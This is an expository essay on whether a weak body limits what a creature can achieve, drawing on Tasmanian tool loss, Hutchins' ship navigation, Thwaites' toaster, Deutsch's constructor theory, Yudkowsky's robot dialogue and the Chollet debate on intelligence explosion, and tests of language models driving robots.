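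By then the Tasmanians had only about two dozen kinds of tool, while people on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, as we would expect if they were easier to learn to make than bone tools. The cold does not explain the losses, since the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a harsher climate and had bows, nets and barbed spears. The Fuegians had also stayed in touch with their neighbours to the north.

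However, nobody has measured α or β for a bone tool, so the threshold of 616 is just an illustration. The model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

### The dispute over Tasmania

According to Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Yet the Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make. Henrich had described the canoes as crude rafts. This is a serious objection, because the model predicts that the hardest skills will disappear first. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

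Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies copy the best expert they can find, since many studies suggest that they mostly learn from their parents. Henrich had already considered this. If a share p of learners copy the best and the rest copy a parent, his equation becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Because p multiplies everything, it slows the change without moving the threshold. But this holds only because Henrich assumed that people who copy a parent lose no skill on average. If they also lose some, as seems likely with a difficult skill, the threshold is higher. If everyone copies a parent, population size makes no difference. Henrich and colleagues answer that people typically learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters.

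Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with other possible causes of complex technology, such as a risky environment. Only two found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues object that many of these studies counted the residents of an area, whereas the theory is about everyone who exchanges ideas, including people in neighbouring groups. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure contact between groups. Laboratory experiments, where researchers can control contact, have supported the theory more. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, reports that skills are more likely to build up in larger or partly connected groups.

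Results from a newer archaeological test are mixed. Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, used radiocarbon dates from Colombia to estimate human activity over time. The growth rate of that activity rose about thirteenfold roughly 3,600 years ago. The earliest goldwork dates from about 3,500 years ago, and the earliest raised fields, which kept crops above floodwater, from about 3,300. But pottery had appeared some 3,000 years before the growth rate rose, and people were managing plants long before that.

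Fajardo and colleagues suggest that a large, stable population lets several inventions appear close together, while a small one produces them slowly and far apart. But two inventions are weak evidence of such clustering. The date of the change is uncertain by a couple of centuries either way, so the goldwork may have come first. Contact with the Andes probably also contributed to goldworking, and raised fields could have helped the population grow.

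### Copying or understanding?

In Henrich's model, nobody needs to know why a tool works. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, think this leaves out the main cause of technological progress, which is people's ability to reason about the physical properties of things, such as what makes an edge cut. They agree that nobody could acquire all the knowledge needed to live in the Arctic, but they think this reasoning lets anybody acquire any one piece of it, and that learning from others speeds this up. On this account, Amundsen needed the Netsilik to show him their clothing, but he also needed to understand what he was seeing.

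Both sides have appealed to an experiment in which people try to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each person has five tries and passes on some results to the next in a chain of five. Maxime Derex and his colleagues devised the experiment and found that the wheels got faster although people did not come to understand them better. Osiurak's team ran a version of it and concluded that technical reasoning did matter. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran it again with 90 people in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). In all three versions the wheel was close to its top speed by the fourth person. Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment cannot separate copying from reasoning because it records only what people do.

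Two later experiments tested when each of them helps. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) had 1,093 people play a fishing game and leave advice for later players, and passed on advice from successful players more often. In half the groups, each bait tended to catch the same fish throughout the game. By the sixth generation, 95.5% of the messages in these groups named a bait and only 23.6% named a fish. In the other groups, the baits' effects changed every generation, and 78.7% of the final messages said which fish to aim for. So a simple recipe seems to suit a stable world, while people in a changing one need to know what the recipe is for. Only the groups in the stable world got better at choosing bait, partly because players in the other groups kept passing on outdated advice about baits.

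*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a plausible idea can keep people from finding a better one. In the experiment, 480 people, in chains of four generations, fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. Scores rose by about 17 points per generation when all the plants were grey, but did not clearly improve when the plants were coloured. Many people matched the nutrients to the flowers, giving red to red flowers and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. They were just as willing as the others to follow the most successful adviser, but they tried fewer alternatives. Reasoning about causes therefore helps a group only if its members also test their theories.

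### Dividing the work

People can also make something together when each of them knows only part of the skill. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship each sighted a landmark and read off its compass direction. They reported these bearings by telephone to a third, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew each bearing as a line on a chart, without needing to see the land. The ship was where the lines crossed, and a third line served as a check. The crew repeated this every few minutes, and the sailors taking the bearings did not need to read the chart.

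As a ship was entering harbour, it lost power and its main compass failed. Each bearing now needed several corrections, which the crew had to add up by hand. They tried various ways of sharing out the sums and, after a few dozen bearings, settled into an efficient one that nobody had designed. One trained sailor understands the whole job and can do it alone in the open sea, where there is more time. The crew divided the work near land because it had to be done quickly.

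In his essay *I, Pencil* (1958), written as a pencil's autobiography, Leonard Read claimed that no one on Earth knows how to make a pencil. The wood was cedar from the western United States, the graphite came from Ceylon, and other people made the lacquer, brass and rubber. Read also counted the people who made the loggers' saws and grew their coffee. His claim is true of the pencil he described, but a patient amateur could make a simpler one by putting a lump of graphite between two strips of wood. Read wanted to show that markets coordinate people better than governments do. His example shows that people can make a pencil without any of them knowing every step, but a state-owned factory would also depend on knowledge spread across many people.

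In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster by himself from raw materials. He took apart one that had cost less than £4, counted around 400 parts, and set out to make a simpler version. He collected iron ore from an old mine and failed to smelt it in a home-made furnace, but succeeded on a small scale with a microwave oven. He couldn't get crude oil to make plastic, so he melted down scrap, and he got his nickel from coins. After nine months and about £1,200, he plugged in his toaster, and the heating element melted within seconds. Even this attempt depended on other people, since he used books, a mining expert's help and somebody else's microwave. He mostly lacked the long series of tools that leads to a toaster factory, which he could not have got from reading.

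### Who has the ability?

The view that only individuals have abilities faces two difficulties. On this view, each sailor has the narrow ability to do his own job, and his colleagues are among his means. The sailor at the chart would then have the wide ability to find the ship's position as long as the others are at their posts, much as the woman under the tree can get the apple as long as she has a stick. But the sailors at the sights could claim the same ability for the same reason. The view also makes it hard to distinguish making something from getting it. Thwaites could easily get a toaster by paying for one, but that did not mean he could make one.

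Alternatively, the ability might belong to the crew. Suppose the navy replaces the sailors one at a time with others who have the same training. The crew can still find the ship's position after the last original member has left. If the navy keeps the same sailors but removes their telephones, they may no longer find the position in time. The ability seems to depend more on how the crew is organized than on who belongs to it.

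Someone who believes only in individual abilities can answer both points. Four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, without the group being a fifth thing that does the carrying. Likewise, the sailors can find the ship's position together. If the navy replaces them, different people can do it together, and if it removes their telephones, they have lost an opportunity. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it means that people can jointly have an ability that none of them has separately.

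Some groups may be agents as well. The ship's crew has a common goal, notices when the three lines do not meet, and takes the bearings again, much as a single agent would. Read pointed out that the miners and loggers who help make a pencil, by contrast, do not work because they want one, and many of them do not know they are helping to make one. A pencil company aims to make pencils, but it does not direct the people who make its suppliers' saws. So people can make pencils together without any agent, individual or collective, being in charge of the whole process.

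A group can lose such a joint ability without any member becoming less skilled. If the graphite miners lost contact with the pencil factory, every miner and machinist would know as much as before, but the factory would soon run out of graphite and stop making pencils.

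## Does a weak body limit what its owner can achieve?

People who work together can make a pencil that none of them could make alone, and a machinist can cut a screw more accurately than any hand could carve one. Both facts count against judging what a creature can achieve by examining its body. But the bodily-limit argument looks sound when we set it out in steps:

1. Bringing about a certain result takes at least a certain amount of some resource, such as force, energy, memory or skill.
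2. The creature's body can supply less than that amount.
3. A creature cannot use more of a resource than its body can supply.
4. So the creature cannot bring about the result.

The argument is valid, and its first two premises are often true. The third is false, because a creature can direct resources that its body does not supply. A crane operator directs the power of an engine, for example, and Turing's clerk uses paper. If the premise is about force, a lever is enough to refute it.

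The first premise can also be misleading, because the strength needed to achieve a result often depends on the method. A worker who can't lift a heavy load whole may be able to carry it in ten parts. To show that a result is out of reach, we would need to know the least strength that any method requires, not just what the obvious method requires.

### Putting a person into orbit

A 70-kilogram person in a low orbit travels at about 7,800 metres per second. Her kinetic energy is

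½mv² = ½ × 70 × 7,800² ≈ 2.13 billion joules

or about 590 kilowatt-hours. A labourer who does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work a day would need about 1,000 working days to supply this. Raising her to a height of 400 kilometres takes roughly another 70 kilowatt-hours.

A thousand labourers could do as much work in one day as it takes to put one passenger into orbit, but that would be too slow, because a rocket typically reaches orbit in about nine minutes. Supplying the passenger's kinetic energy alone in that time takes 3.9 million watts, as much as 53,000 labourers produce. Even if we could assemble that many, they would have no way of pushing the passenger to orbital speed.

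Yet hundreds of people have been in orbit. About 60 litres of petrol, a tankful for a large car, contain 590 kilowatt-hours of energy. A real launch takes far more, because the rocket also has to accelerate its own structure and the fuel it has not yet burned. If its exhaust leaves at speed u and the rocket has to gain speed Δv, then

starting mass / final mass = e^(Δv/u)

Almost none of the energy that takes a rocket to orbit comes from human muscles. The rocket must gain 9.4 kilometres per second, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3.3 kilometres per second, it must weigh about 17 times as much at launch as it does in orbit. It therefore burns about 16 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram that reaches orbit, and most of the mass that gets there is tanks and engines, not passengers. Engineers improve on this by dropping empty tanks on the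 way up.

The law of conservation of energy requires that the energy for a change come from somewhere, but not that it come from the person who arranges its release, so the law does not support the bodily-limit argument. The physicist David Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, offers a way to distinguish the source of the energy from whatever arranges its release. He defines a constructor as anything that can cause a change in other things and remain able to cause it again. A catalyst is a simple example. Iron speeds up the reaction that turns hydrogen and nitrogen into ammonia, but it supplies none of the energy and the reaction does not use it up.

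Deutsch also considers a machine that works until its battery runs down, which is not a constructor because it loses its ability to do the job. But if we treat the battery as one of the things the machine works on, along with its raw materials, the rest of the machine can be a constructor. Similarly, we can say that a launch team causes the launch and treat the fuel as one of the things the team works on.

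### Two machines discuss early humans

The fullest recent treatment of the bodily-limit argument is *On Fleshling Safety*, a fictional dialogue published in October 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings about AI. Its characters, Klurl and Trapaucius, are robots who have lived for hundreds of millions of years. Trapaucius once put a simple self-copying chemical on a lifeless planet. When he last visited, 20,000 years ago, its descendants included humans, who chipped stones into hand axes and used these to make bows and arrows. Klurl fears that humans may have become dangerous by now. Trapaucius thinks their limitations make this impossible.

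| Limitation | Trapaucius's argument | Klurl's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and energy | Their hands would break, and their bodies could not power the necessary machines | They can build something stronger than hands, and power it with sunlight or burning fuel |
| Short lives | None of them lives long enough to learn everything the work requires | They can work together |
| Separate minds | They cannot copy skills to one another, so nobody could understand the whole project | Each needs to understand only the neighbouring parts, and markets can connect them |
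| Poor arithmetic | They cannot learn to multiply twenty-digit numbers | No step requires them to do this without an external aid |
| Slow thought | They think ten million times more slowly than robots | In 20,000 years they can still take some 60 trillion steps of thought, one after another |
| Slow progress | They took about a million years to get from fire to bows | Progress can speed up as they find better ways to think |

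Trapaucius's argument about energy relies directly on the false premise. He says that the creatures would break the law of conservation of energy if they ran such machines, because their bodies could not produce enough power to turn them. Klurl answers that if Trapaucius's own reactor were too weak for a job, he would look for another source of power, so he should not assume that the creatures would give up.

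People have worked around the limits on memory and learning much as Klurl suggests, with paper, crews and trade. Trapaucius estimates that a human can take in about a billion words or parts of words in a lifetime, while a young robot learns what it needs from about a trillion. So a thousand people could together learn all of it if no two of them learned the same thing. In practice it would take more people, because those who work together need some knowledge in common.

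Klurl's main complaint is that Trapaucius thinks of an obstacle and then stops. One workable method proves that something is possible, but to prove it impossible, Trapaucius would have to rule out every method, including any the creatures might invent later.

The argument from slow progress concerns what the creatures are likely to do, not what their bodies allow. Klurl replies that a robot's mind speeds up suddenly in adolescence, and that creatures who develop logic, mathematics and experiments could speed up too, though less abruptly. This reply shows that faster progress was possible, but not that anyone should have expected it. A visitor half a million years ago would also have found hand axes, and if he had predicted a technological civilization within 20,000 years, he would have been wrong.

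### An author who knows the ending

When the robots arrive, they detect radio broadcasts and discover that people have nuclear weapons. Some readers objected that this proves very little, since Yudkowsky already knew how human history turned out. Klurl's suggestions about markets and new sources of energy come true because Yudkowsky took them from that history.

One reader used a parody to argue that bad arguments against a prediction are not evidence for it. A character worries that a random-number machine will produce 8,888,888,888 next, and his companion gives a series of foolish reasons why it won't. The machine then produces that number, so the worrier is right, but only by luck.

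Another reader replied that Klurl is only denying Trapaucius's right to rule these possibilities out, not claiming to know what the robots will find. Real examples support that objection better than invented ones, which might turn out to be impossible.

The reply defeats the bodily-limit argument because Trapaucius says that creatures with weak hands, short lives and poor arithmetic cannot develop advanced technology, and a single real case refutes this, whether or not Yudkowsky knew about it beforehand. The objection still works against anyone who concludes that such creatures usually develop it. If they did so on only one planet in a million, the people discussing the question would still live on that planet, so we can't infer from human history how common this is.

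Klurl has a separate reason for hurrying to the planet. He thinks that nobody lives for hundreds of millions of years by taking even small risks, and that the robots know too little to call this one small. He can therefore favor caution without thinking that the creatures are probably dangerous.

### Laws of nature and missing knowledge

Deutsch goes much further than Klurl. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical change that the laws of nature do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge" (excerpted in Eliason, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*). He does not think that human bodies are well suited to their surroundings, and points out that even primeval Oxfordshire might kill him within hours. People survive there today because of what they have built.

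Deutsch starts by supposing that nobody could ever bring about a certain change, whatever they knew. This would be a regularity in nature, and he thinks the laws of nature explain every such regularity, so the laws would forbid the change. If he is right, only the laws of nature and missing knowledge limit what people can make.

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that Deutsch's claim is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. The essay replies that Deutsch means nothing prevents people from acquiring the knowledge they need. This claim is more interesting, but the argument about regularities does not support it. At most, that argument shows that the right knowledge would be enough to solve a problem, not that anyone can acquire it.

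The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe was stranger than people can imagine. Richard Dawkins agrees, because human brains evolved to deal with the small range of things that mattered to our ancestors. Deutsch answers that explanations, unlike genes, can be about anything. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013), he says that evolution can produce knowledge only of things that affected whether a gene spread, so it could not produce knowledge of quasars. He counts any being that can create new explanations as a person, whatever planet it lives on.

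People have learned a good deal about quasars, so Haldane's suspicion cannot be right about everything remote from our ancestors' lives. It could still be right about some things, and we could hardly list the explanations we are unable to understand. Turing's clerk gives Deutsch some support, since with enough paper the clerk could carry out any calculation that a cleverer being could. But he might not understand the calculation or live long enough to finish it.

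Deutsch's claim is also less sweeping than it sounds, because he applies it to changes made in a given time and with given resources. If Franklin's 129 men could not have fed themselves with what they had, even knowing everything the Inuit knew, Deutsch would have to say that the laws of nature made this impossible under those conditions. He still accepts that time and materials limit what people can do, but he counts these limits among those set by the laws of nature.

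No one has proved that simple tools can always lead to more capable ones. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) discusses universal constructors, which are devices that could carry out any physically possible task if given the right instructions. The paper presents a theory of such devices as a future goal, and it predicts, but does not provide, a proof that less capable constructors could build a universal one. It also raises the possibility of a threshold between systems that can do only a narrow range of tasks and systems that can keep extending what they build. If there is such a threshold, it might help explain why people have gone so much further than crows in toolmaking.

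### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, the French AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, emphasized bodies and surroundings much more. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that an AI could not rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people, because a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Improving the brain alone, he thought, is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

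Chollet asks what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. Human brains come prepared for hands that grasp and eyes that turn with the head, so he doubts such a brain would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that controls movement may or may not adapt, but people can also learn by deliberate effort. They have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and he expects they could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console.

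This reply works only if somebody has already built the console, and a baby on the sea floor doesn't have one. Chollet is probably right that the baby would die. But an ordinary human baby would also die within days if nobody looked after it, so the example is better evidence that babies are helpless than that an octopus body is limiting.

A better test would be a whole population of adults with human minds and octopus bodies. They would have at least two problems more serious than having eight flexible arms. Octopus mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young could not learn from them. The population also could not light an ordinary fire under water, so baking pottery or smelting metal would be very hard, though they might find another way, perhaps by working on the shore.

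Chollet also writes that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that civilizations, not individuals, solve the hardest problems. The fate of Franklin's crew and the troubles of the Polar Inuit support his view that culture is important. Yudkowsky objects that combining many brains does not always produce a better one. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. But chess is a poor example of shared work because each side has to agree on a single move, while a ship's crew can divide the work, with one sailor handling the landmarks and another the chart.

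Chollet thinks people's ability to solve problems lies mostly in their shared tools, which is a reason to reject the bodily-limit argument's premise that they can use only what their bodies supply. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how quickly a better mind could overcome the limits of its surroundings. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that humans still achieve far more than chimpanzees do.

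Software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, are the reverse of Yudkowsky's example because they have no bodies and must learn to control a machine shaped like a person. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated robot with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in new surroundings. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding on an abacus, but no model managed to leave a single item of laundry in the washing machine.

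Physical robots are harder to control. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models now rank above programs designed specifically for robots. But in one test with real robots, the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. The AI company Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled the movement. *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that such programs may soon be able to use any device on the internet, though delays between commands still limit them. A program without a body can therefore already move things, but only after somebody has connected it to a machine.

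### What the body still limits

We can repair the bodily-limit argument by looking for a series of steps instead of a single effort. A creature, or a group of creatures, can bring about a result if it meets these conditions:

1. It can take a first step with its body and whatever is within reach, and this step gives it a new means.
2. A series of further steps leads from there to the result, and the means it has gained so far are enough for each one.
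3. It has enough time, materials and knowledge to complete the series.

A body puts a result permanently out of reach only if it blocks every such series.

Deutsch similarly conjectures, as a law of physics, that a network of tasks is possible if each task is possible and produces what the next one needs. But he calls a task possible if the laws of nature allow it, whether or not a particular creature can do it.

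He adds that a task can be possible even if its parts are impossible on their own. Nobody can raise a lift without using energy, or lower its counterweight without releasing any. But if the two weigh the same and are joined by a cable, one can rise as the other falls, and they need outside energy only to overcome friction. Someone who checks each part of a plan separately may therefore reject a plan that would work.

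Once a series of steps has begun, a creature's strength may matter surprisingly little. Suppose that each new tool doubles the power that its maker can direct. If the body supplies r and the result takes R, the number of tools needed is the smallest whole number n for which

n ≥ log₂(R/r)

A labourer who produces 75 watts would need n = 16 tools to reach the 3.9 million watts in the orbit example. A creature with half the labourer's strength would need 17, and one with an eighth of it would need 19. Real tools have never improved this regularly, and the steps from a campfire to a rocket included many discoveries that had nothing to do with power. But the calculation shows how a large difference in strength can become a small difference in the number of tools needed.

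Being unable to take the first step is a much more serious limit. A creature too weak to knock a flake off a stone can never start with stone tools, however long it lives, so it has to start with something else or not at all. It also has to understand what the flakes are useful for. Some capuchins knock sharp flakes off stones but apparently don't understand their use.

Later steps can also fail, for reasons unrelated to the body. The Polar Inuit did not know how to build kayaks, and Thwaites lacked the machines to build a working toaster.

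The original argument holds when there is no time for a series of steps, or when the goal itself rules out tools. Someone alone under a fallen beam has to lift it with her own strength or whatever she can reach, even if she could build a crane given a year. A weightlifter who raised the bar with a crane would not win a medal.
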